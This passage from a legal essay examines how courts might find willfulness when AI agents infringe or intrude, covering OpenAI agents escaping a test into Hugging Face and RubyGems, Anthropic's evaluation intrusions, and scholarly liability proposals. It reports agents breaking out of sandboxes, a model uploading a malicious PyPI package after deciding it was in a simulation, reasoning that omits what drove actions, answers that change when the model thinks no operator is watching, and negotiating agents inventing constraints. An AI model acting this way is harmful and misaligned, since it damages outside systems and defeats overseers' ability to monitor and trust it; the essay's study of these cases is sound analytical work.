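The internal signs are the only evidence that could show the July intrusion itself was willful, since no outsider is known to have warned OpenAI about it beforehand. They are strongest as evidence that OpenAI had notice of the risk of further escapes from the same test environment, and weaker as evidence that it had notice of a risk to Hugging Face in particular. The clearest human decision to let agents continue came on June 27, when on-call staff allowed the test to go on. But the known damage over the next week was to OpenAI's own systems, and a company can't be liable to itself. To connect that decision with Hugging Face, a plaintiff would need evidence that somebody saw the agents as a threat to outsiders.

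Incidents that came to light later could supply such evidence. Constantin reports that agents attacked RubyGems in May, two months before they entered Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee knew about that attack in May, the July 7 restart looks much worse, because the company would have known that its agents were already breaking into other people's systems. If OpenAI discovered the attack only when it reviewed its records after July, the attack proves nothing about the company's state of mind at the restart. This is why California's complaint that OpenAI won't describe every incident it knows about matters. The state needs to know when an employee learned of each incident as well as when it happened.

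An outside warning is relevant only to conduct that came after it. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI used Hugging Face's services, but the announcement did not identify the agent as OpenAI's. OpenAI knew from July 20 that the agent was its own. If its agents had gone back into Hugging Face in August because staff had left a similar test running, the argument for willfulness would have been strong even without the attorneys general's letter. The letter strengthens that argument most where a new test reaches a new target, because the attorneys general told OpenAI to stop a whole category of testing. The two complaints now give OpenAI some of the same notice, much as a patent complaint may put a defendant on notice of the patent.

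General awareness of risk is usually the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. The public warnings OpenAI gave before July about AI-powered hacking showed that it took the subject seriously, so they are hard to use against it. Its later statements are more specific. On August 26 it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. If agents escape from another of its tests, OpenAI can still argue that it took reasonable precautions, but it can't credibly claim that it hadn't thought of the possibility.

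## Whether an AI system's own behaviour can supply the missing intent

On day 1 of the photograph example, the agent reads a web page on which the owner refuses permission, then makes 760 more copies. Suppose no other warning arrives. If an employee of the deployer had read the same page and kept copying, a court would readily find those copies willful, because the employee's knowledge would ordinarily count as the deployer's. The maximum award would be $115.2 million. Because software made the copies and no person saw the page, the deployer can argue that the maximum is only $24 million.

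That difference looks odd even to people who don't think software has a mind. Several scholars have proposed ways to reduce or remove it, mostly by arguing for what courts or legislatures should do. But the nonprofit LASST is already testing a related idea by alleging that OpenAI's agents themselves acted "knowingly".

### Reasonable care in place of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose holding the people who design and use AI to an objective standard instead of looking for a mental state in the software. An objective standard doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking. Negligence law already uses one, so a careless driver is liable however good their intentions were. Where a law requires intent, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

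Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that the law's reasons for protecting people who lacked a guilty mind don't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker had some understanding that their words were threatening. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that without this requirement, people unsure where the legal line lay would censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

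But the deployer, not the program, pays the damages, and that risk can deter deployers from lawful work. A museum that wants an agent to collect out-of-copyright pictures might give up the project if one missed notice could cost it $150,000 a picture.

In the photograph example, the owner would have to prove that the deployer set up or supervised the agent unreasonably. She might show that the deployer let the agent copy from any site without checking for refusals, even though such a check was cheap. She wouldn't need to prove that anyone saw her page. The developer might also have to pay if it designed the agent carelessly, because Ayres and Balkin would match each company's duty to its part in producing the system.

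Ayres and Balkin accept that a language model can't infringe willfully, and say liability should depend on whether particular humans acted reasonably. This approach fits copyright's scale of awards badly, because acting unreasonably is negligence, which the Ninth Circuit says isn't enough for the highest awards. If a court applied their general rule anyway, a careless deployer would face the same maximum award as one that copied out of spite.

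The proposal therefore works better as advice to legislators. Ayres and Balkin mention a December 2023 Senate bill that would have removed the mental-state requirement for certain securities violations involving AI, but would have excused anyone who "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. For copyright, they suggest a similar condition on fair use, the defense that allows some copying without permission. AI companies could rely on it only if they had taken reasonable precautions, which might include filters and a duty to respond to owners' requests. If lawmakers extended that condition to agents, a deployer whose agent had no way to recognize a plain refusal would have trouble meeting it.

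### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay would keep the idea of intent but let courts find it in an agent's conduct. They argue that courts have never observed intent directly. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm, but the court enforced it because his words and conduct had looked serious. Criminal juries likewise infer purpose from what a defendant did. If an agent behaves in a way that would lead a court to infer intent in a person, the court could treat its conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the agent is conscious. The same conduct might count as intentional in a civil suit but not in a prosecution.

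They propose five factors for deciding when to do this.

| Factor | Why it matters | The agent that copies photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The further the system's conduct goes beyond its instructions, the less it resembles a mechanical extension of them | Strong, because the deployer asked for lighthouse pictures and the model chose the sites and files |
| Goal persistence | Adapting to obstacles suggests purpose | Strong if the agent found a way around a block, weaker if it just went on to the next file |
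| Inducement of reliance | Designers who make a system seem caring or authoritative can expect people to depend on it | Absent, because the photographer never dealt with the agent |
| Opacity | If nobody can reconstruct the system's behavior, demanding proof of a specific human intent may defeat every claim | Depends on how much the deployer logged |
| Deployment context | Risky fields such as finance and health care, or vulnerable users, justify a lower threshold | Weak |

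Gervais and Nay don't assign weights to the factors, so two judges could easily disagree about this agent.

They also ran two experiments to test whether agents behave as the factors describe. In the first, an agent had to build a small web service with user logins while the test environment produced faults, such as missing software and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal, and it hardly ever repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all four types of fault occurred together than when the faults were mild, apparently because severe faults forced it to abandon its first approach. In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software license 100 times. They always reached agreement, but they claimed budget limits and costs that weren't in their instructions.

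These results make it harder to dismiss agents' behavior as random, but the obstacles in the first experiment were technical faults, such as a missing file, and working around those is different from disregarding an owner's instruction to stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. Gervais and Nay offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiments.

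Persistence may also show only that the photograph agent was still pursuing its goal of collecting pictures of lighthouses, whereas willfulness depends on how it responded to the refusal. If the agent copied at the same rate before and after reading the page, its behaviour gives no sign that the refusal registered. If it read the page and then began requesting the files through a different address, the owner would have something much closer to the evidence that juries use against people.

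Gervais and Nay discuss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) as a model for courts. The suit concerned the death of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a chatbot. The judge let the case proceed, focusing on the product's design and the harm the company could foresee. But the claims included negligence and product liability, which don't require intent. The ruling therefore supports holding companies responsible for what their systems do more than it supports calling the systems' conduct intentional.

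The deployer would pay under this proposal, much as employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. One objection is that this amounts to strict liability (liability without fault), because none of the five factors concerns the precautions a deployer took. A deployer that tested its agent for months could get the same result as one that tested nothing, if the two agents behaved alike. Gervais and Nay can reply that a careful employer is also liable for an employee's wrongs. That reply is good for ordinary damages but weaker for an increased award, because the increase condemns a blameworthy choice, and in the employee's case somebody made one.

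Gervais and Nay compare AI systems with animals to show that nonhuman behavior can have legal consequences without personhood. The law makes owners pay for harm done by dogs they know to be dangerous, without deciding what the dog intended, so the comparison also suggests that courts can do without a finding of intent. Gervais and Nay say fault-based liability will often be insufficient for AI, and they mention compulsory insurance, compensation funds and liability placed on the enterprise, none of which requires a court to call the agent's conduct intentional.

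They are more cautious about criminal law, where they would punish only people, mainly for recklessly deploying a system in a risky field. They would use experiments like theirs to show what deployers must have known. They also suggest that refusing to test an agent could support a finding of willful blindness. Under *Global-Tech*, though, failing to test isn't enough by itself.

### What the software can prove about people

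The photographer's claim would require less new law under Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" method, which treats the agent's features only as evidence about the people who built, configured and used it. A court would not have to find that the agent itself intended anything. The goals these people gave the agent are evidence of their intent, its predictions of what they could foresee, and its safeguards of how much care they took.

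To judge care, they use a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If a check for refusals would cost $5,000, and without it there is a 10% chance of a $200,000 loss, the expected loss is $20,000 and the deployer should have paid for the check.

Mukherjee and Chang then draw a diagram with arrows between the people, companies and AI systems involved, and grade each arrow heavy, moderate or light. They return to their hypothetical system that writes market reports and sends out bots to copy material. They suppose that its developer rewarded it for collecting data quickly and gave legal compliance a lower priority. The system's log contains a warning that infringement is highly probable, followed by a note that the system is proceeding anyway, and the only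 safeguard is a list of known pirate sites. They grade the developer's arrow heavy. A user who innocently asked for a report gets a light arrow, especially if the product hid the bots, but a user who told the system to bypass a competitor's access restrictions gets a heavy one.

For the photograph agent, the owner would want the system prompt, the settings and the log. If the deployer had told the agent to put volume ahead of permission, she could argue that a person had decided in advance to disregard refusals like hers. That is close to recklessness under existing law, whether or not anyone at the deployer had seen her page. If the deployer had told the agent to obey refusals and the agent didn't, the same records would help the deployer. The developer might then be at fault, or perhaps nobody would be. All of this assumes that the logged text is a reliable guide to why the agent acted,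 which is a separate problem.

The method works best when people designed the harmful feature on purpose. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. government alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and that its workflow discouraged landlords from departing from its recommendations, for instance by making them justify each departure. A private suit produced settlements of $141.8 million with 27 landlords. If the government's allegations are true, someone at RealPage chose to make landlords justify their departures. The photograph agent may be a harder case, because possibly nobody decided that it should ignore refusals.

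Mukherjee and Chang's article, dated March 4, 2026, three weeks before the *Cox* decision, treats specific knowledge of infringement as enough for contributory copyright liability. After *Cox*, a logged warning does less to establish a developer's liability for a customer's copying, but it can still help show that a direct infringer acted willfully.

Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of training data goes too far if taken literally. They argue that a large model has "embedded knowledge" from the countless documents on copyright and privacy it was trained on, so its developer can't claim ignorance of the risks those documents describe. By that reasoning, a company that trains a model on most of the internet knows nearly everything on it, including claims that contradict each other. They concede that courts would have to work out the limits. A sensible limit would allow training data to rebut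 a claim that some general danger was unforeseeable, but not to prove knowledge of one owner's refusal. The court in *Viacom* similarly distinguished knowing that infringement is common from knowing of particular clips. The photographer doesn't need the argument, because her page was in the agent's prompt.

The objection that the method punishes companies for building capable models is harder to answer. Mukherjee and Chang say that the better a system's predictions are, the more its developer must do to monitor and act on them. A developer whose software flags likely infringement creates evidence against itself that a competitor without such a detector avoids creating. Mukherjee and Chang can answer with *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. The court found fault even though most of the industry didn't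 supply radios. By analogy, a developer that leaves out an available detector can also be at fault.

That answer works for negligence but not for willfulness. A direct infringer with no detector may be careless, while one that ignored its detector may be reckless and face a maximum award five times as high. The difference is defensible, since ignoring a warning is worse than never having one, but a cautious lawyer might advise against building the detector. Mukherjee and Chang try to correct this incentive by treating documented compliance with recognized safety standards as strong evidence of care, which would help a company that acts on what its detector finds.

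### Scores for what a company knows

Perrier looks for the missing knowledge in the company's information systems, using the score described earlier, which combines a search's speed and reliability. The full proposal divides the error rate into three parts: the search may miss the fact (r), the model summarizing the results may misstate it (g), and the final check may fail (v). If these errors are independent,

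total error = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v)

Because a system may do better in tests than in use, Perrier also calculates a cautious score. One way is to raise each measured error rate by √(ln(1/d) ÷ 2n), where n is the number of tests and d is the accepted chance that the true rate is above this raised rate.

| Legal state | What the proposal requires |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran the search, and its cautious score ≥ a high threshold |
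| Constructive knowledge | The best available search has a score ≥ a threshold of reasonableness, even if nobody ran it |
| Willful blindness | The company is aware that the fact is highly probable, a search with a score near 1 is available, and someone deliberately avoids running it |
| Recklessness | The company relies on a search whose cautious score is far below the threshold, or on one that nobody tested |

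The photographs can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the deployer can search the agent's log for refusals in six minutes, the reference time is an hour, and both knowledge thresholds are 0.8. The three error rates are 4%, 2% and 1%, so the total error is about 6.9%, which leaves 0.931. Dividing this by 1.1 to allow for the search time gives a score of about 0.85. Because this is above 0.8, the deployer has constructive knowledge of the refusal from day 1, even though nobody has searched for it.

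Suppose the deployer runs the search and finds the page. If it measured each error rate with 200 tests and set d at 5%, the formula adds 8.7 percentage points to each rate, and the cautious score falls to 0.64, which is too low for actual knowledge. With 20,000 tests, the score is 0.82, which is high enough. If a manager had read the same page, the deployer would clearly have actual knowledge under ordinary law. The formula also gives a company a reason to test less, since fewer tests mean a lower cautious score. Perrier partly prevents this by treating reliance on an untested system as reckless, but that doesn't cover a deployer that never searches its log, because it isn't relying on the search.

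The account of willful blindness is closer to existing law. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator tells a financial firm which transaction patterns suggest sanctions evasion, and a manager orders staff not to run a query that would take seconds. The photograph deployer isn't in that position on day 1, because it has no particular reason to think the owner has refused. It would be much closer to the firm's position if an employee proposed searching for refusals and a manager said no for fear of what the search would find.

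Whoever holds the log and can search it would be liable. For a fully hosted agent, that might be the developer, which could then have constructive knowledge of every refusal its agents read in millions of tasks. This again treats a company as if it knew everything, and better search tools make the problem worse. A court could avoid it by setting a higher threshold for companies that had no reason to search their logs.

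Perrier also describes a toy simulation with 62 invented documents, in which a company using keyword search competes with one using a language model. Perrier designed the simulation to produce clearly different results for the two companies, so it illustrates the formulas but can't show that courts should adopt them.

### Scores for purposeful behavior

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose grading the agent instead of the company. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without a prompt), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan over time) and coherence. The average determines the system's level, from 0 to 4. Level 3 begins at an average of 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6.

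The paper presents the test as a proposal and does not yet measure a real system. Its only score, about 3.0, is for a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts. The paper acknowledges that human graders may disagree and that systems may behave differently when they are being tested.

Averaging would be a serious problem if a court used the score as evidence of knowledge. An agent with full marks for four qualities and none for foresight would average 3.2 and reach level 3, although a zero means it anticipates nothing. The photograph agent might also score higher for ignoring the refusal than for reading the page and stopping, because the test gives more marks for goals that persist through distraction and interruption.

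Chiappetta and Mahari mainly want to use the score before any harm occurs, to decide how much supervision a system needs. The score doesn't determine who pays. But if the deployer knew the score was high, that could still help the photographer argue that leaving the agent unsupervised was reckless. Developers can lower the score, for example by limiting an agent's memory or how far ahead it plans.

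*Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), proposes an "intention quotient" for judging, after an accident, how far an automated system's behavior was intentional. The method requires a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, which is easier to build for a car approaching a pedestrian than for an agent reading the open web. Even with an accurate measurement, the photographer would still have to connect the agent's behavior to the deployer's mental state.

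### Punishing the AI itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider making an AI system itself criminally liable when it causes harm for which no identifiable person is criminally responsible. Their case for punishment starts from two features of existing law: courts already convict corporations, which have no minds of their own, and some offenses require no mental state. Convicting an AI system could express public condemnation and deter the people who build and own such systems, since they would risk losing something valuable.

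Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that punishing AI isn't justified, because it would require radical legal changes and might have serious drawbacks. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with broader civil liability. Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion, arguing that a system can't be shamed or deterred and that its developer or deployer would bear the cost of any penalty anyway. Critics cited by Mukherjee and Chang add that an AI "person" without assets could shield the humans behind it from paying.

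Punishing the agent would not help the photographer, because if a court ordered it deleted, the deployer could start another copy within a minute. Investigators can still look into the deployer, who chose the task and received the pictures.

Under existing criminal law, a person who deliberately uses someone incapable of guilt, such as a young child, to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Mukherjee and Chang think AI fits the role of this "innocent agent" perfectly. The rule could apply to a deployer that orders its agent to ignore refusals, but not to one that never expected the agent to ignore them.

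### A careful deployer whose agent continues anyway

These authors would all rather hold people or companies responsible for an agent's conduct than the agent itself. They disagree most clearly about cases where nobody seems to have done anything wrong. Suppose the deployer tells its agent to obey refusals and tests it on 1,000 pages that each contain one. The agent stops at 998 of them, and the deployer arranges to check the log every week. On day 1 the agent reads the photographer's refusal and, for reasons nobody can discover, keeps copying until the check at the end of day 7. By then it has made 280 copies, 240 of them after day 1. The deployer owes damages for infringement either way, up to $8.4 million if none of the copies were willful and up to $37.2 million if the 240 later ones were.

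Mukherjee and Chang would probably find no one culpable, unless the software had flagged the refusal and the deployer had ignored it. They say that finding no fault is correct when the harm was truly unforeseeable and the safeguards were reasonable. Ayres and Balkin would probably also find that the deployer acted reasonably. But their presumption that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions supports finding intent, because two failures in 1,000 tests made another one foreseeable.

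Gervais and Nay's approach is more favorable to the photographer. The agent chose its own steps, kept to its goal and can't be explained, so three of their factors favor treating its conduct as intentional, though a court could demand more before increasing an award. Under Perrier's approach, a weekly check may not have been enough to avoid constructive knowledge if the deployer could have searched the log in six minutes. But constructive knowledge still isn't the knowledge or recklessness that copyright law requires for willfulness.

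These answers reflect a disagreement about what the extra $28.8 million is for. If it is meant to condemn a choice, Mukherjee and Chang have the better approach, which is also the closest to current law. If it is meant to make companies bear the risks of the agents they profit from, the fact that nobody chose to continue shouldn't matter, but then a legislature could impose the cost openly without calling the copying willful. The photographer might not find either answer satisfying, because she could have asked for the full $37.2 million if the deployer had hired a temp who read the same page and kept copying.

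## What logs, system prompts and written reasoning can prove

The photographer may never find a witness who admits to reading her refusal and leaving the agent on. Most of her evidence will be files. A person usually wrote the system prompt, while software produced the log and the written reasoning, which is the text a model generates as it works towards an answer or action. The current legal test is still what a person knew or intended, so she has to explain whose state of mind each file reveals.

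### The system prompt and its edits

A system prompt is evidence of what its author wanted. An instruction such as "ignore notices that forbid copying" is good evidence of recklessness by itself, because the author chose in advance to disregard every such notice. Vaguer wording is weaker evidence, since "keep trying if a page is blocked" may refer to an owner's refusal or to a server that often times out. The author's messages from the week the prompt was written may be the only way to tell.

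A system prompt instruction to obey refusals helps the deployer, although it also proves that somebody there expected the agent to encounter them. If nobody there had heard of any failures, the instruction suggests an honest belief that the agent would comply. But the deployer can hardly claim to have relied on it if a manager received weekly reports of refusals the agent had ignored and did nothing except leave the instruction in the prompt.

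Silence in these records is the most ambiguous evidence. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would check the log for where the agent departed from its task and whether it ever asked the user to approve the sponsorship. That is a good way to decide what the user authorized, but it doesn't show whether he had thought about the risk of an unwanted purchase. Similarly, in the photographer's case, a prompt that doesn't mention refusals doesn't show whether its writer had thought about them.

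The prompts from Anthropic's security tests, in which its models entered outside organizations' systems, contain evidence that helps both sides. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the model could look for the secret information it had to find. The mistaken statement about internet access supports Anthropic's position that it meant to keep the tests closed, but the missing limits suggest carelessness. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

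An edit made to the agent's instructions after a warning usually proves more than the original text, because its author knew something new. Suppose that on day 15 someone at the deployer adds "do not mention copyright notices in your reports". If the deployer keeps a version history, it will show when the edit was made and from which account, and the author will struggle to explain it except as a response to the previous day's alert. A more responsible edit, such as "do not copy from this photographer's site", also proves that somebody understood the objection and could change the instructions.

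Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove fault for earlier harm, to avoid discouraging repairs. The photographer therefore can't offer the responsible edit of day 15 to prove that the deployer was at fault for copies made on day 10. But the rule doesn't stop her from using the edit to prove fault for the copies of days 16 to 20, because it came before them. She may also use it to prove that the deployer controlled the agent, if the deployer disputes that.

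A court also needs to know who wrote each instruction. Some may come from the deployer and others from the developer, a template or another AI model. An order to ignore refusals is much weaker evidence against a deployer that received it in a template and never opened the file.

### Logs that nobody read

An action log can prove that an objection reached the agent, and when. It proves what a person knew only if that person read the entry. Federal evidence law already makes this distinction. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind, which is relevant only if that person heard it. But if reading the log was somebody's job, the deployer may have notice of the objection without knowledge of it.

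Anthropic's tests also show that an intrusion recorded in a log can go unnoticed for months if nobody reads the log. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 stored test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified the three intrusions, the earliest from April. On July 27 it tried to notify all three organizations, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

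If one of those organizations sued over an April intrusion, the transcripts would be excellent evidence of what the model did but poor evidence that Anthropic knew about it at the time, since Anthropic says it did not know until the review that the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic concedes that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which helps a plaintiff prove negligence. Proving recklessness would require more, such as evidence that an employee had earlier suggested checking whether the tests were offline.

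The speed of the review makes it harder for a large developer to argue that it has too many logs to search. But the first search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The set included a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other case as serious.

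A company that stopped after the first search would honestly have believed there were three incidents. A court should hesitate to conclude that it knew about the fourth merely because the transcript was on its servers. It would be different if someone had pointed out the missing transcripts and a manager had decided not to look.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that duties to report incidents begin when a company knows of them, and that few developers could afford a search on this scale. A thorough search, like an infringement detector, can also give a company the knowledge that makes later inaction willful. The photograph deployer has less excuse for not searching, because it has only one agent and 20 days of records, and after the day 3 email it had a name to search for.

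### How well written reasoning explains an agent's conduct

Written reasoning looks like the best evidence of why an agent continued, because it often includes an apparent motive. Researchers have tested its reliability by changing what a model sees and checking whether the change appears in the reasoning.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. One hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, followed by the answer. Claude mentioned that hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

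*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports tests without planted hints. The researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. They looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for the small model GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. This is more encouraging, but the method catches only reasoning that contradicts itself, and consistent reasoning can still omit something that affected the answer.

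Those models are now old, and answering quiz questions isn't much like working for 20 days. Anthropic's follow-up study of September 2026 is closer to the photograph example because its agent continued despite signs that it should stop. The agent, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead.

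The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, such as the response from a website. The copies judged 79% of these to be signs of a real system. In the original reasoning, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for only 1% of its actions. It had treated the evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored whether the system was real. The model could evidently recognize the signs out of context.

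The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, this time with more obvious signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was a live computer on the public internet ended its attempts to upload the package there.

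The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When the researchers interrupted the run to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. That rose to 27% when they told it the answer was a private note no operator would see.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested warnings directly by inserting a message that reminded the model to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, but in only 40% when three more rounds of its own work came after it in the prompt. Without a reminder, it never stopped. So even if the photographer proves that her refusal was still in the prompt when the agent made the five-hundredth copy, the refusal may have had little effect by then.

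These results are limited because most come from replays of a single incident, other AI models graded many of the answers, and rewording a question could change the response. But they led Anthropic to correct its own account. In July it had written that the models believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September it conceded that it had been too quick to treat the model's statements as proof of its beliefs. Anthropic misread the reasoning at first despite having a developer's full access to the model, and a jury could easily do the same.

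Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up questions more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its attempts to read the model's internal activity produced only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Yao argues that research into the internal workings of neural networks isn't yet reliable enough for a court to depend on.

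Written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report, that incidents may become harder to investigate.

### What one line of reasoning can show

Suppose the photographer finds the line "The owner objects, but I will continue" in the agent's reasoning from day 1. This is good evidence that her refusal was in the prompt. The evidence is stronger if the log also contains the page, because a model can misdescribe what it has read. The line also proves that the software could pick out a refusal on the page. That makes it harder for the deployer to argue that no practical check would have found the refusal, because searching the reasoning for the word "objects" would have been enough.

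The line doesn't prove why the agent continued. In the Mythos 5 replays, the model's actions stayed much the same while its stated view of the situation changed. The photograph agent might likewise have copied the next picture even if it hadn't written the second half of the sentence. The line also doesn't prove that anyone at the deployer knew of the refusal or wanted the agent to ignore it. To prove that, the photographer needs evidence that a person there read it.

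Once someone reads the line, it becomes very strong evidence against the deployer. An employee who opens the log on day 5 learns from it that the owner has refused and that the agent is continuing anyway, which is clearer notice than most lawyers' letters would give.

A line that favors the deployer needs the same caution. If the agent wrote "we probably have a license for these", the deployer can't claim that as its own good-faith belief unless an employee also believed it. An employee who read the line and relied on it might have an excuse, though a weak one if there was no license on file. Reasoning like this can also mislead automatic monitors. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation led them to find no real harm.

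Written reasoning that never mentions the refusal proves little. The models that Chen and colleagues tested usually didn't mention the hints that had changed their answers, so an agent could take account of a refusal, or work around it, without mentioning it. The deployer may not have the full reasoning either, because some developers give customers only a summary.

### Hearsay, authentication and proposed Rule 707

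Hearsay is, roughly, a statement that a person made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Judges generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. An agent's log mixes human words with machine output, so a judge may have to treat parts of the same page differently.

The refusal on the photographer's web page isn't hearsay if she offers it to prove that the deployer had notice, because the words matter for that purpose whether or not they are true. The page is hearsay if she offers it to prove that she owns the pictures, so she should testify about her ownership herself. The deployer's system prompt raises little hearsay difficulty, since the rules let a party use an opponent's own statements against it.

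Entries the software generated usually aren't hearsay, because the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), an illegal reentry case, prosecutors used a satellite image with a marker and map coordinates to prove that agents had arrested the defendant on the American side of the border. The Ninth Circuit held that the marker wasn't hearsay if the mapping program had placed and labeled it automatically, though it would have been if a person had typed the label. Furman's report likewise describes the hearsay rule as a poor fit for AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

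Authentication means showing that a record is what the party says it is, and the threshold is low. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a witness describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify a machine-generated record in writing instead of testifying. The certificate establishes only authenticity, so the deployer can still argue that the software recorded the wrong page or time.

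The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) is open to question, because "accurate result" sounds more like a test of reliability than of authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a law-review essay, discusses a warning in a committee memo that abolishing the rule could cause problems for simple machine records. A time-stamped list of downloads is presumably one such record.

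Logs can also be faked, since anyone can now produce a convincing screenshot of one. The federal committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) to address AI fakes but is holding it in reserve, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with the problem. Under the draft, a party who alleges that a record is an AI fake would first have to offer evidence that could support that finding. The other side would then have to prove that the record was more likely than not authentic.

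Proposed Rule 707 would set a reliability test for AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The party would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

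Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 isn't in force and may never be. According to the law firm Proskauer, public comment ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026, the advisory committee discussed the responses on May 7, and its parent committee sent the draft back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee arranged a symposium for October. Its purpose is to decide whether the two draft rules are needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a group representing corporations and defense lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

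If Rule 707 took effect, it would probably cover an AI system's conclusion, after searching 20 days of logs, that they contain no refusals. It probably wouldn't cover a plain list of the pages an agent opened, because that isn't an opinion. A deployer that wanted to rely on such a search would usually need an expert. A photographer might also need one if she offered a line of written reasoning to prove what caused the agent to continue. Her expert would have to address the experiments on how often such reasoning leaves things out.

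Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a different proposal, by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. He thinks the existing rules work well for expert testimony but leave a gap when an ordinary witness repeats an AI system's statements. For example, no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones a jury hears.

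That would work well for the police officer but less well for an agent's reasoning. One existing exception covers statements about the speaker's own state of mind at the time. To apply it to "I will continue", a judge would have to decide whether software has a state of mind, which the law of willfulness has not yet required.

### Deleted and missing logs

Companies delete logs routinely, to save money and protect users' privacy. They must start keeping relevant ones when they should reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a warning letter can trigger that duty even if it doesn't mention records. (The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 left nothing to inference and listed what they wanted it to keep.)

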